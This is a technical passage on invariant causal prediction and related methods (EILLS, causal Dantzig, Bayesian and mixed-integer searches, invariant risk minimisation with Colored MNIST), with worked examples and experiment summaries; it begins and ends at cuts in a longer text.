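Suppose environment D differs from A only in that the noise in Y has variance 2. With A, B and D, every set fails the ordinary test. If we set V to 1, {X1} and {X1, X2} pass on A and B, and no other set passes on any pair, so ICP correctly returns {X1}. However, with A, B and C, where ICP's assumptions already hold, the same allowance lets the empty set pass on A and C, so ICP misses the cause it would otherwise have found.

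### Hidden variables

An unmeasured cause of Y is harmless if it is unrelated to the measured direct causes and no environment changes its distribution. It then acts as part of the noise in Y. The difficulty comes from confounders, which are hidden variables that influence both Y and one of its measured causes. For example, let H be hidden:

- H ← N(0, 1)
- X ← H + N(0, s)
- Y ← X + H + N(0, 1)

Suppose s is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The coefficient from regressing Y on X is 3/2 in the first and 6/5 in the second, so {X} fails the invariance requirement. The empty set also fails, because the variance of Y is 6 in the first and 9 in the second. Invariant causal prediction therefore returns the empty set, even though the causal coefficient of X is 1 in both environments.

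Peters and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis for such cases. For some coefficients γ, Y − γ·X must have the same distribution in every environment, but it no longer has to be independent of X. In the example, the variance of Y − γ·X is (2 − γ)² + (1 − γ)²s + 1, which is the same for both values of s only if γ is 1. The weaker hypothesis therefore rules out the empty set and recovers both the cause and its coefficient.

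The coverage guarantee still holds as long as the environment does not affect H or act directly on Y. Peters and colleagues also prove that the causes are identifiable if the second environment adds independent noise to the inputs in every direction.

Economists often handle confounding with an instrumental variable, which affects X but affects Y only through X. The environment could serve as one here, but the usual two-stage estimate requires the environment to shift the mean of X, and in this example it changes only the variance. With two environments, the two-stage estimate can also handle only one input, and it doesn't allow Y to influence X. The weaker hypothesis avoids all three restrictions.

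Ordinary regression no longer gives the right γ, so a general test has to search a grid of possible coefficients. This takes more computation, and the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Why a wrong model can still return only causes

Applying ordinary ICP despite a confounder can produce a wrong answer as well as an empty one. Suppose W influences Z, Z influences Y, and a hidden H influences both Z and Y:

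- W ← N(0, s)
- Z ← W + H + N(0, 1)
- Y ← Z + H + N(0, 1)

H again has variance 1, and s changes from 1 to 4. The set {Z} fails because its coefficient changes from 4/3 to 7/6. But {W} and {W, Z} both pass. For {W}, the coefficient is 1 and the residual variance is 6 in both environments. ICP returns W, which is only an indirect cause of Y.

Under faithfulness and with perfect tests, this is the worst that can happen. The argument adds the environment to the causal graph as a variable E, with an arrow to every variable it intervenes on. A set passes exactly when it blocks every path between E and Y. If both neighbouring arrows on a path point into a variable, that variable blocks the path unless the set contains it or one of its effects. Any other variable on the path blocks it if the set contains that variable.

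If a passing set contains variables that do not cause Y, even indirectly, then removing one that has no effects elsewhere in the set opens no path between E and Y. Removal could only open a path through this variable that has an arrow leading out of it. Following the arrows from there can't lead to Y, because the variable does not cause Y, or to E, because nothing influences the environment. The path must therefore reach a meeting point downstream. That meeting point and its effects are also effects of the removed variable, so none of them are in the set and the path stays blocked.

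Repeating this step removes every variable that does not cause Y, and the remaining set still passes. The output lies within this set, so it contains only direct or indirect causes of Y.

### The smallest invariant set

Even when every assumption holds, the direct causes are usually one invariant set among several. Patel proves that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effect of Y, provided the environments meet two conditions:

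- Parent activation: every set that omits a direct cause fails in some pair of environments.
- Descendant activation: every set that contains a direct or indirect effect of Y fails in some pair of environments.

The direct causes are then the unique minimal invariant set, the one contained in every other invariant set. The theorem follows almost immediately from these conditions, so it is more useful to know when they hold. Parent activation holds if, for each direct cause, some environment changes that cause's distribution given the other direct causes, and the change does not cancel out before reaching Y. The cases in the second and third rows of the earlier table fail this requirement.

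Parent activation alone makes the direct causes the unique minimal invariant set, so ICP recovers all of them. Descendant activation only removes larger sets from the list of invariant sets. For example, adding environment C to A and B removed {X1, X2}.

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions for its own model and also requires that the wrong predictors do not exactly compensate for omitted true ones.

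Patel checked the predictions on eight random nonlinear models at each sample size, with eight inputs, three direct causes and five environments. The table gives the share of cases in which each prediction held.

| Sample size | Direct causes pass | Incomplete subsets of them fail | Direct causes plus a non-effect pass | Single effects fail | Direct causes pass and no smaller set does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
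| 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The last column is lower because many tests have to be right at once. This makes choosing the smallest accepted set riskier than taking the intersection, since one wrongly accepted small set determines the answer.

In a second experiment, with 1,000 inputs and four direct causes, Patel stopped the environments from disturbing the causes, which violates the parent activation assumption. The overlap between the intersection and the true set, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.03. The output became nearly empty and contained few false causes. Patel controlled the assumptions in these small simulations, so the results support the theory but don't show how often real environments satisfy those assumptions.

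When parent activation fails, there may be several minimal invariant sets. Mogensen and colleagues propose reporting their union. In their example with X3, the union is {X1, X2, X3}, whereas ICP returns the empty set. They prove that the union contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, includes everything ICP would report, and is itself invariant. However, the union doesn't distinguish direct from indirect causes, and the method needs tests with enough power to reject sets that are not invariant, which ICP's guarantee does not require.

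### Stable blankets

Someone who cares more about predicting Y than about finding its causes may prefer a larger invariant set. The Markov blanket of Y consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable helps to predict Y. But the blanket may include effects whose relation to Y changes between environments.

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) defines a smaller set, the stable blanket. It excludes every direct effect of Y that an environment acts on directly, along with everything downstream of those effects. The stable blanket is the smallest set of the remaining variables that keeps all their information about Y. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) notes that, in the basic setting without hidden variables or cycles, Y is independent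 of the interventions given this set. With no interventions, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket, and with enough interventions it shrinks to the direct causes.

In the running example, environments A and B do not change the mechanism of X2, so the stable blanket is {X1, X2}, even though X2 is an effect of Y. Its expected squared error is 1/2, compared with 1 for X1 alone. Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket gives the smallest squared error among sets whose regression carries over to new environments, provided the new environments involve the same kinds of intervention. Environment C breaks this condition, and the predictor fitted on A and B has an error of 1.25 there, worse than using X1 alone. If C is among the environments considered from the start, the stable blanket is {X1}.

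Ordinary regression doesn't recover this set by itself. In a toy model from the same paper, environments shift X2 by different amounts, and pooled least squares gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + V), where V is the variance of the shifts. The weight falls as V grows, but it never reaches zero.

Pfister and colleagues' method averages regressions over many subsets of predictors, giving the most weight to those that are both stable and accurate. They applied it to protein levels of 3,939 genes in the livers of mice on low-fat and high-fat diets, with a known cholesterol gene as the target. Many of the genes it selected belonged to the cholesterol pathway or an adjacent one, and the method also sorted them by whether their relation to the target changed with diet. A gene with a stable relation could be a cause of the target or an effect that diet does not directly alter, so it is a candidate for further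 experiments.

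## Can the search over every subset be avoided?

With p inputs, ICP must test 2^p subsets, which is about a million for 20 inputs and about 10^15 for 50. Assuming that Y has at most s causes cuts the number to roughly p^s, which can still be far too many. For one yeast gene with 6,169 candidate causes, there are about 39 billion sets of three or fewer.

The usual remedy, as in the yeast study, is to screen the inputs first and run ICP only on the few that best predict Y. This weakens the error guarantee, because the proof of coverage relies on testing the true set of causes, and screening may drop one of them. If it drops a direct cause with probability δ, the chance of naming a false cause can rise from α to α + δ, and ICP does not limit δ. Screening can drop causes because effects of Y often predict Y better than its causes do. In the original version of the running example, a screen that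 kept only one input would keep X2 and drop the cause.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, simulated data with 450 inputs, of which at most ten belonged to the true set. They selected ten inputs with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then ran ICP on those ten. ICP almost never recovered the exact set, mainly because of the screening. With many environments, often no subset of the ten inputs passed the test. They scored this as a failure of coverage, which is a little harsh, since an empty output contains no false causes.

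### Solving equations for the coefficients

Causal Dantzig, which Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2019, doesn't search over subsets at all. It looks for coefficients β such that, for every input X_j, the average of X_j(Y − β·X) is the same in every environment. With two environments, this gives p linear equations in p unknowns:

(G_B − G_A)β = Z_B − Z_A

Here G_e is the matrix of averages of X_j·X_k in environment e, and Z_e is the list of averages of X_j·Y. In the running example, a and b are the coefficients of X1 and X2. Environments A and B give only a + b = 1, and environments A and C give only b = 0. All three together give the causal coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.

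The averages have to be equal, but they don't have to be zero, so the method can handle hidden confounders. In the earlier example where a hidden H influences both X and Y, the average of X(Y − γX) is (1 − γ)(1 + s) + 1. This is the same for s = 1 and s = 4 only if γ equals the causal coefficient, 1.

The method assumes that all the structural equations are linear and that environments only add noise to the inputs. If an environment instead changes the equation for X2 from Y plus noise to 2Y plus noise, the average of X2(Y − X1) at the causal coefficients rises from 1 to 2, so those coefficients no longer satisfy the method's equations. ICP allows this kind of change. A version of the method for many inputs adds a lasso-type penalty and remains easy to compute, but *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* notes that the penalty shrinks the coefficients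 and may select the wrong variables.

NegDRO (negative weight distributionally robust optimisation), which Wang, Hu, Bühlmann and Guo proposed in 2024, also assumes additive interventions, but it looks for coefficients with the same expected squared error in every environment. It minimises the worst weighted sum of the errors, where the weights add up to one but some may be negative. A low error in one environment therefore doesn't help if the error elsewhere is higher. In the running example, the expected squared error is

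(1 − a − b)²s + (1 − b)²t + b²v

This is equal in A and B only if a + b = 1, and equal in A and C only if b = 0, so the three environments again identify the causal coefficients. The optimisation problem isn't convex, so in general an algorithm could get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The theory that makes the problem manageable relies on the interventions being additive.

### A penalty on the selected inputs only

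Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), by Fan, Fang, Gu and Zhang (2024), does not restrict how the environments change the inputs. It minimises

Σ_e w_e E_e[(Y − β·X)²] + γ Σ_{j: β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e w_e (E_e[(Y − β·X)X_j])²

E_e is the average in environment e, and the weights w_e add up to one. The first term is the average squared error, and the second is a penalty for lack of invariance, with strength γ. The penalty is "focused" because it ignores inputs with a coefficient of zero. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every input in the regression, so the penalty is zero exactly when β is the least-squares solution for the remaining inputs in every environment.

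At the causal coefficients of the running example, the residual Y − X1 is the noise in Y. Its product with X1 averages zero in all three environments. Its product with X2 averages 1, because X2 contains the same noise. The penalty ignores X2 because its coefficient is zero. A penalty that covered every input would wrongly penalise the causal coefficients.

With equal weights on A, B and C, the two terms are:

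| Predictor | Average squared error | Penalty before multiplying by γ |
|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 3 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled ERM, 2/3·X1 + 1/3·X2 | 2/3 | 2/9 |

The causal predictor minimises the EILLS objective over all possible coefficients if γ is above about 2.2. The squared error distinguishes it from a predictor that uses no inputs, which the penalty alone can't do, so EILLS can find a cause in some cases where ICP finds none. With only A and C, for example, EILLS selects X1 if γ is large enough.

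With only A and B, however, the predictor ½X1 + ½X2 has a penalty of zero and a squared error of ½. EILLS selects it over the causal predictor for every value of γ and so includes X2, an effect of Y, while ICP correctly returns {X1}.

Fan and colleagues' identification condition rules out such cases. They call an input endogenous if it is not a cause of Y but is correlated with the noise in Y when the environments are pooled, as X2 is. The condition is that for every set containing an endogenous input, the least-squares coefficients differ between at least two environments. Two environments, such as A and C, can be enough.

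γ also has to be large enough, and how large depends on how much the coefficients vary. In the original version of the running example, the best weight on X2 hardly differs between the two environments. Using X2 also cuts the average squared error from 15 to about 0.9. EILLS then selects X1 alone only if γ exceeds about 160, whereas the experiments described below mostly set it between 20 and 50. (The right value depends on the units of the inputs.) With a large enough γ, EILLS does tolerate the change in the noise of Y that makes ICP reject every set in this example.

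The method in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) is closely related to EILLS and matches its convergence rate up to logarithmic factors. With n observations in each of E environments, the error in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to √(p/(nE)). The required n grows with γp and with γ² times the number of causes, again up to logarithmic factors. Environments that differ only slightly need a larger γ and therefore more data.

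### Curved relations and quantiles

Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan (2025) extended EILLS to nonlinear relations by using a neural network g as the predictor. They assume that Y is some function of its causes plus noise that averages zero given those causes. It is no longer enough for the residual to be uncorrelated with each input, because it might still depend on, say, the square of X1. Each environment therefore has a second network f, which sees only the inputs that g uses and tries to maximise the average of

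(Y − g)f − ½f²

The largest possible value is half the average square of the residual's mean given those inputs. It is zero only if g is right on average for every combination of their values. The method is called "adversarial" because it trains g to predict Y while keeping this maximum small. Like the linear version, it will wrongly choose a set containing an effect of Y if that set gives the same regression function in every environment and predicts better than the causes.

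Fu and Jiang instead predict a quantile of Y, such as its median or 80th percentile. Their method replaces the squared error with the standard loss for quantiles. In the penalty, it replaces the residual with an indicator of whether Y falls below the prediction, minus the intended probability. The method's key assumption is that, given the true causes, Y falls below the correct prediction with the same probability in every environment. Fu and Jiang prove that, under an identification condition like the one for EILLS and with enough data, the best solution with high probability keeps every cause of that quantile and excludes every endogenous input. It may still include harmless inputs that are uncorrelated with the noise.

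Quantiles can reveal causes that methods based on averages miss. In one simulation, an input affected the spread of Y but not its median. The method often missed this input at the median but almost always found it at the 80th percentile. Quantiles are also less sensitive to extreme values. When the noise in one of two environments had infinite variance, the quantile estimates stayed close to the truth, while the EILLS estimates did not converge as the sample grew.

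The strength of the penalty, γ, also matters. In a simulation with 12 inputs and 300 observations per environment, the quantile method recovered the three true causes for γ between 10 and 1,000. Above that, it tended to replace two of the causes with a single input, a noisy mixture of them, because the penalty far outweighed prediction error.

### Is there a fast method for every case?

The search probably can't be avoided. According to Wu and colleagues, *Fundamental computational limits in pursuing invariant causal prediction and invariance-guided regularization* (Gu et al., 2025) proved that finding an exactly invariant solution is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows polynomially with the number of inputs. Exact minimisation in EILLS still means trying every subset, because its penalty jumps when a coefficient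 moves away from zero.

Extra assumptions can make the problem tractable. If there are at most s causes, for some fixed s, the number of subsets to search grows polynomially with p, on the order of p^s, but this is practical only when s is very small. If the interventions are additive, the problem reduces to the linear equations of causal Dantzig. Gu and co-authors also propose an efficient estimator that balances invariance against predictive accuracy. According to Fu and Jiang, it needs a stronger identification condition than EILLS.

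NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a search that skips most subsets may still work well on typical data.

### Faster searches

Bayesian invariant prediction, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, gives each set S a probability proportional to

prior(S) × product over all observations of g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S)

Here g is a model of Y fitted to the pooled data, and p_e is the same kind of model fitted to environment e alone. If S is invariant, the two models agree and the ratio is close to 1. Otherwise the pooled model fits worse and the probability falls.

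If exactly one set is invariant and the models are correct, the probability of that set tends to 1 as the data grow. The remaining probability shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate that depends on how much the environments differ. If several sets are invariant, as {X1} and {X1, X2} would be in the running example with A and B, they share the probability.

Computing these probabilities exactly still requires going through every subset. For larger problems, Wu and colleagues give each input its own probability of belonging to the set and adjust these p probabilities by gradient steps. This approximation treats each input's membership in the set as independent of the others', so it can't represent a conclusion such as "either X1 and X2, or X1 and X3". The convergence theorems apply only to the exact version.

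The mixed-integer method (2026) minimises the pooled squared error plus two penalties, one on the number of inputs and one on an invariance score. The score adds up, over pairs of environments, the squared differences in the least-squares coefficients and in the residual variances. Each input has a switch that is either 0 or 1. Allowing fractional values makes the problem convex, and its solution gives a lower bound on the objective. A solver can discard a branch of subsets when the branch's lower bound is no better than the best solution found so far. The solver may still take exponential time in the worst case, but if it stops early, it gives a bound on how far its answer is from the optimum.

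Comparing residual variances helps when the coefficients happen to agree across environments. In one example, regressing Y on one of its effects gives a coefficient of ½ in both environments, but the residual variance is 1 in one and 1.5 in the other. With 500 observations per environment and parameters close to these, EILLS often included the effect. The problem in this example is limited data, because with unlimited data and a large enough γ, EILLS would choose the cause, whose average squared error is 1, compared with 1.25 for the effect.

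The mixed-integer paper proves that the method recovers exactly the true causes with probability at least 1 − 7/p under three main conditions. For every set with an endogenous input, the coefficients or residual variance must differ between environments. No causal coefficient may be too small, and the sample size per environment must be at least of the order of the maximum set size times log p.

A simpler algorithm adds or removes one input at a time as long as the objective improves. It is not guaranteed to find the best set, but in tests with up to 50 inputs its estimates were essentially the same as the exact solver's, and it was much faster.

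### How many inputs, and how accurate?

For each method, the table gives the largest number of inputs in its own experiments and the main comparison with ICP, which sometimes comes from a smaller problem.

| Method | Most inputs | Comparison with ICP |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant quantile regression | 12 | Estimates converged to the true coefficients, unlike ICP's |
| Bayesian, exact | 10 | Found the exact set with fewer environments |
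| Bayesian, approximate | 6,169 | 371 correct gene predictions, compared with 67 for screened ICP |
| Mixed-integer, exact solver | 50 | More reliable in an example with ten inputs |
| Mixed-integer, one input at a time | 100 | Recovered the exact set more often than screened ICP |

EILLS also did well in the simulation with 12 inputs when the noise was normal. For larger problems, the mixed-integer paper ran EILLS on 15 inputs selected by screening. Causal Dantzig and NegDRO handled up to 100 inputs in the same comparison, but its environments changed the structural equations in ways that break the assumptions of both methods.

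That comparison also put ICP at a disadvantage. Screening cut its inputs to ten, but problems that started with 30 or more inputs had more than ten true causes, so ICP could not have recovered every cause in those problems.

The yeast result is more impressive. Wu and colleagues used an updated version of the gene-deletion data described earlier, with 262 wild-type samples. Their approximate method searched all 6,169 candidate genes for each target. Of the methods compared, it had the highest share of correct predictions among those that could be checked. It also found 27 of the 67 effects that screened ICP found.

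For a test with known causes, the mixed-integer paper used a light tunnel, which is a computer-controlled device with a light source, two rotating polarisers and several sensors. The target was an infrared sensor reading. Five of the 11 inputs were true causes: the red, green and blue light settings and the two polariser angles. With enough environments, the one-input-at-a-time algorithm best balanced finding true causes and avoiding false ones, ahead of EILLS and ICP, even though it assumes linear effects and the angles have nonlinear effects.

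Gu and colleagues' neural method found no causes in this test, even after more than 1,000 seconds. But the rival method's paper, which reports the test, shortened the neural method's training, so the result mainly shows that the neural method is slow to train.

### The loss of error control

With normal noise and an exact test, ICP limits the chance of naming a false cause at any sample size, however little the environments differ. The theorems for the newer estimators require the environments to differ enough and the sample to exceed some unknown size, and more data may not help if the environments are too similar.

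The mixed-integer paper shows this with a simulation in which no environment disturbs the equation for one of Y's effects, as with X2 in environments A and B. With 400 to 10,000 samples per environment, EILLS, the Bayesian method and the mixed-integer estimator usually returned invariant sets, but they selected more false causes than ICP. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with ten inputs, ICP almost never selected a false cause, though with few environments this was mostly because it selected no inputs at all. The Bayesian method and EILLS were similarly reliable only at around 20 environments.

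The mixed-integer approach can also test whether each input is a cause. For each input, it finds the most invariant set that excludes that input. If even this set clearly fails to be invariant, the input belongs to every invariant set and must be a cause. This takes p searches instead of 2^p tests, with the significance level divided by p. A bootstrap sets the threshold for rejecting invariance by simulating how much the invariance score would vary by chance. In simulations with ten inputs, the test kept the rate of false causes below 5% and found more true causes than ICP. But its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples with a fixed number of inputs, and with environments A and C it would return nothing, as ICP does.

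## How does invariant risk minimisation learn an invariant representation?

The methods described so far choose among the measured variables as given. This makes sense when a variable means the same thing in every example, as the activity of a particular gene does. A pixel has no such fixed meaning, because the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and part of a cow in the next. Arjovsky argues in his thesis that no fixed subset of pixels can have a stable relation to the label when the object may appear anywhere, and that it is unclear what a causal graph between pixels would mean. Text has the same problem, since the fifth word of one review need not correspond to the fifth word of another.

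Choosing pixels can fail even when the object is always in the same place. Suppose each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green, and the colour is an unstable feature. Each image consists of two grids of numbers, one for red and one for green. Any inked pixel carries information about both shape and colour, so no choice of pixels keeps the shape and drops the colour. Discarding the green grid, for example, would leave the green digits blank. Adding the two grids together removes the colour, but the sum is a new feature computed from the pixels, so a search over subsets cannot find it. The search would also be impractical, because two grids of 14 by 14 pixels have about 10^118 subsets.

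### The definition and the objective

IRM learns features instead of selecting them. A representation Φ turns the input X into features Φ(X), and a final layer w turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is w∘Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues define Φ as eliciting an invariant predictor across a set of environments if the same w achieves the lowest expected loss possible with those features in every environment.

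This is equivalent to a condition on the data. For squared error, the best prediction from a set of features is the average of Y among examples with those features. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the proportion of those examples in each class. So one final layer can be optimal in two environments, e and e′, exactly when

E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every feature value h that occurs in both.

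ICP requires the whole distribution of Y given the chosen variables to be the same in every environment. With squared error, IRM requires only the average of Y given the representation to be the same, so the noise in Y can be larger in one environment than in another. This is why IRM can handle the original version of the running example, where ICP rejects every set of variables. IRM's condition applies only to representation values that occur in more than one environment, so a representation whose values never overlap between environments satisfies it automatically.

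Invariance alone is not enough. In the running example, a representation that returns zero for every input is invariant, because Y has mean zero everywhere, but it is useless for prediction. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate of the invariant predictors:

- minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where e runs over the training environments
- subject to w being an optimal final layer for Φ in each of those environments.

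This is a two-level optimisation problem. To check whether one candidate Φ meets the constraint, a program has to solve a separate optimisation problem in each environment. Training a neural network makes thousands of small changes to Φ, and repeating the check after each one would be very slow. IRMv1, the practical version, replaces the constraint with a penalty that a program can compute directly.

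### From the constraint to a penalty

The penalised objective has the form

Σ_e [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)]

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that w is linear and the loss is squared error. Let M_e be the matrix of average products of the features in environment e, and z_e the list of average products of each feature with Y. The optimal final layer w_e then solves the normal equations, M_e·w_e = z_e.

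An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w_e. To see why it works badly, take the running example with a noise variance of 10 in Y and 1 in X2. Let the features be X1 and c·X2, and let w be (1, 0), which uses only the cause. The representation depends less on X2 as c shrinks, so a good penalty should fall smoothly to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest replacing the distance with the squared length of M_e·w − z_e, which measures how badly w violates the normal equations. The two penalties are:

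| c | Distance between final layers | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance penalty grows without bound as c approaches 0, the right answer. However small a nonzero c is, the optimal final layer w_e can still use X2 by multiplying the feature by 1/c, so w_e moves further from (1, 0) as c shrinks. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce the penalty, would therefore increase c and make the representation depend more on X2. (Arjovsky and colleagues also say that this penalty approaches zero for large c, but in this example it levels off at about 0.83.) The second penalty is c² times the squared noise variance of Y, so it falls smoothly to zero as c does.

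Training can still shrink the second penalty towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant. For example, multiplying the features by 0.001 and the final layer w by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty a million times smaller. Fixing w in advance and training only Φ prevents this. It doesn't restrict which predictors can be learned, because Φ can incorporate any invertible change to the final layer.

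For linear predictors, w can even be the single number 1. Let v be the predictor's coefficients, and let ∇R_e(v) be the gradient of its risk in environment e, which gives the rate at which the risk changes as each coefficient increases. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex and differentiable, v is a linear invariant predictor exactly when v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment. This means that rescaling the whole predictor would not reduce its risk in any environment. In the two environments of the original example, the causal predictor (1, 0) has gradients of (0, −20) and (0, −40), so the condition holds. Giving X2 some positive weight would reduce the risk in both, but rescaling the predictor leaves that weight at zero.

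With the final layer fixed at 1, Φ(X) is itself the prediction. For squared error, the violation of the normal equations is then the average of Φ(X)² minus the average of Φ(X)·Y. This is half the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1. Other losses have this derivative too, so the same penalty can be used with them. The result is IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

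If the model has several outputs, such as one score per class, IRMv1 multiplies all of them by the same w.

This condition is weaker than the original definition. A zero derivative shows that no rescaling of the output would help, while the definition compares w with every possible function of the features. Arjovsky notes in the thesis that a zero derivative guarantees an optimal layer only when the loss is convex in w. The loss is convex for linear layers with squared error or cross-entropy, but generally not for nonlinear layers. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difference between the condition and the definition can matter even in very simple problems.

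### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training often uses small random batches of data, which give a noisy estimate of the derivative. If g is the true derivative, the square of this estimate is too large on average, because it averages g² plus the variance of the estimate. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by computing the derivative on two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying the results, which gives g² on average.

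In the original version of the running example, the causal predictor has a true penalty of zero, but squaring derivatives estimated from batches of 100 would give it an average penalty of 20, summed over the two environments. The pooled ERM solution would get about 2.9, so the less invariant predictor would look better because of the bias in the estimate.

### The penalty in the running example

In the original version of the example, the noise in X1 and the noise in Y have the same variance, q, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For the predictor a·X1 + b·X2, half the derivative in the penalty is

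q·[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²

This is zero for both values of q only if the bracket and b² are both zero. Then b = 0 and a(a − 1) = 0, so the penalty is zero only at the zero predictor (0, 0) and the causal predictor (1, 0).

Each risk and penalty in the table is a sum over the two environments. The last two predictors minimise the IRMv1 objective for the values of λ shown.

| Predictor | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Summed risk | Summed penalty |
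|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Pooled ERM | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 1.875 | 0.687 |
| IRMv1, λ = 41 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 7.2 | 0.086 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.055 | 26.9 | 0.0000075 |

The causal predictor has 16 times the summed risk of the ERM solution, so it has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM solution only when the penalty weight λ is large, above about 41. However, IRMv1 doesn't switch from one to the other at that point, because a compromise between them has a lower objective than either.

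The weight on X2 then falls slowly as λ grows. Close to the causal predictor, a small weight b on X2 reduces the risk in proportion to b, while the penalty rises only in proportion to b⁴ if the weight on X1 is adjusted to match. So b is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of λ, and halving b requires increasing λ about eightfold. Even at λ = 100,000, fixing X2 at one million would shift the prediction by about 55,000. The predictor is far less sensitive to X2 than the ERM solution, but if X2 may take any value, its out-of-distribution risk is still infinite for every finite λ in this example.

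The starting point matters too, because the objective isn't convex. At λ = 100,000 it has local minima very close to the zero predictor, with a summed risk of about 60. Gradient descent stays near the zero predictor if it starts at one of these minima, but ends up near the causal predictor if it starts from the ERM solution. This is one reason to train with little or no penalty at first and raise λ later.

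### Synthetic data

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the running example, with ten causes and ten effects of the target. They drew 1,000 samples from each of three training environments, in which some of the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, 2 or 5. There were eight versions of the experiment, one for each combination of three choices:

- The method sees either the causes and effects themselves or a scrambled version, in which every input is a linear mixture of them.
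- There is either no hidden confounder or a ten-dimensional one that affects the causes, the target and the effects.
- The noise that changes along with that of the causes is either the target's or the effects'.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* measures the error in the weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. It reports that IRM estimated both sets of weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions, and in most cases was orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM. ICP left out most of the inputs, so its weights on the effects were small but its weights on the causes had large errors.

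The comparison with ICP is uneven because only one of the eight versions of the experiment satisfies ICP's assumptions. In the others, the data are scrambled, there is a hidden confounder, or the noise in the target changes. The results therefore support the claim that IRM works in a wider range of conditions more strongly than the claim that it beats ICP where both apply. The authors chose λ using the noisiest of the three training environments, so they did not need data from a separate test environment.

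### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Colored MNIST has two training environments and one test environment, and Arjovsky and colleagues make each image in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label, which is the target.
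3. Choose a colour that matches the final label (green for 0, red for 1), and then switch it with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

Because of the label noise in step 2, colour predicts the label better than shape does during training. A classifier that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in all three.

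An invariant predictor can be at most 75% accurate. It has to ignore the colour, because the relation between colour and label changes from one environment to the next. The shape can be used to predict only the preliminary label, which differs from the final one in a quarter of the images.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The average accuracies were:

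| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

No rule based on shape and colour can average more than 85% in the training environments, so the ERM network must also have memorised some of the noisy training labels. Its test accuracy is above 10%, which suggests that it used the shape to some extent.

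The greyscale network shows the accuracy achievable when someone removes the colour by hand. The authors describe it as only slightly better than IRM, though the gap is about six percentage points. IRM's accuracy dropped by about four points between training and test, far more than the greyscale network's, so IRM probably still relied on the colour a little. Plots of the label against the network's output also show that IRM was not perfectly invariant, especially for extreme outputs. The authors suspect there were too few examples with such outputs to estimate the differences between environments.

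Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, one for the shape's label and one for the colour, so that it can be solved exactly. With labels coded as −1 and 1, squared error and unlimited data, ERM predicts 0.89 when both bits indicate class 1, and −0.31 when the shape indicates class 1 but the colour indicates the other class. The predictor therefore follows the colour whenever the two disagree, and is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. IRM predicts 0.5 or −0.5 according to the shape alone. The version with a linear final layer gives the same answer for these flip rates, though not for all others. So for squared error, the objective has the right solution for this task, and IRMv1's shortfall in the experiment may come from limited data, a finite λ or the training process.

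Colored MNIST can't show that IRM is better than every alternative. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve the task equally well, because the mix of digits and the share of each class are the same in all three environments.

### How was λ scheduled and chosen?

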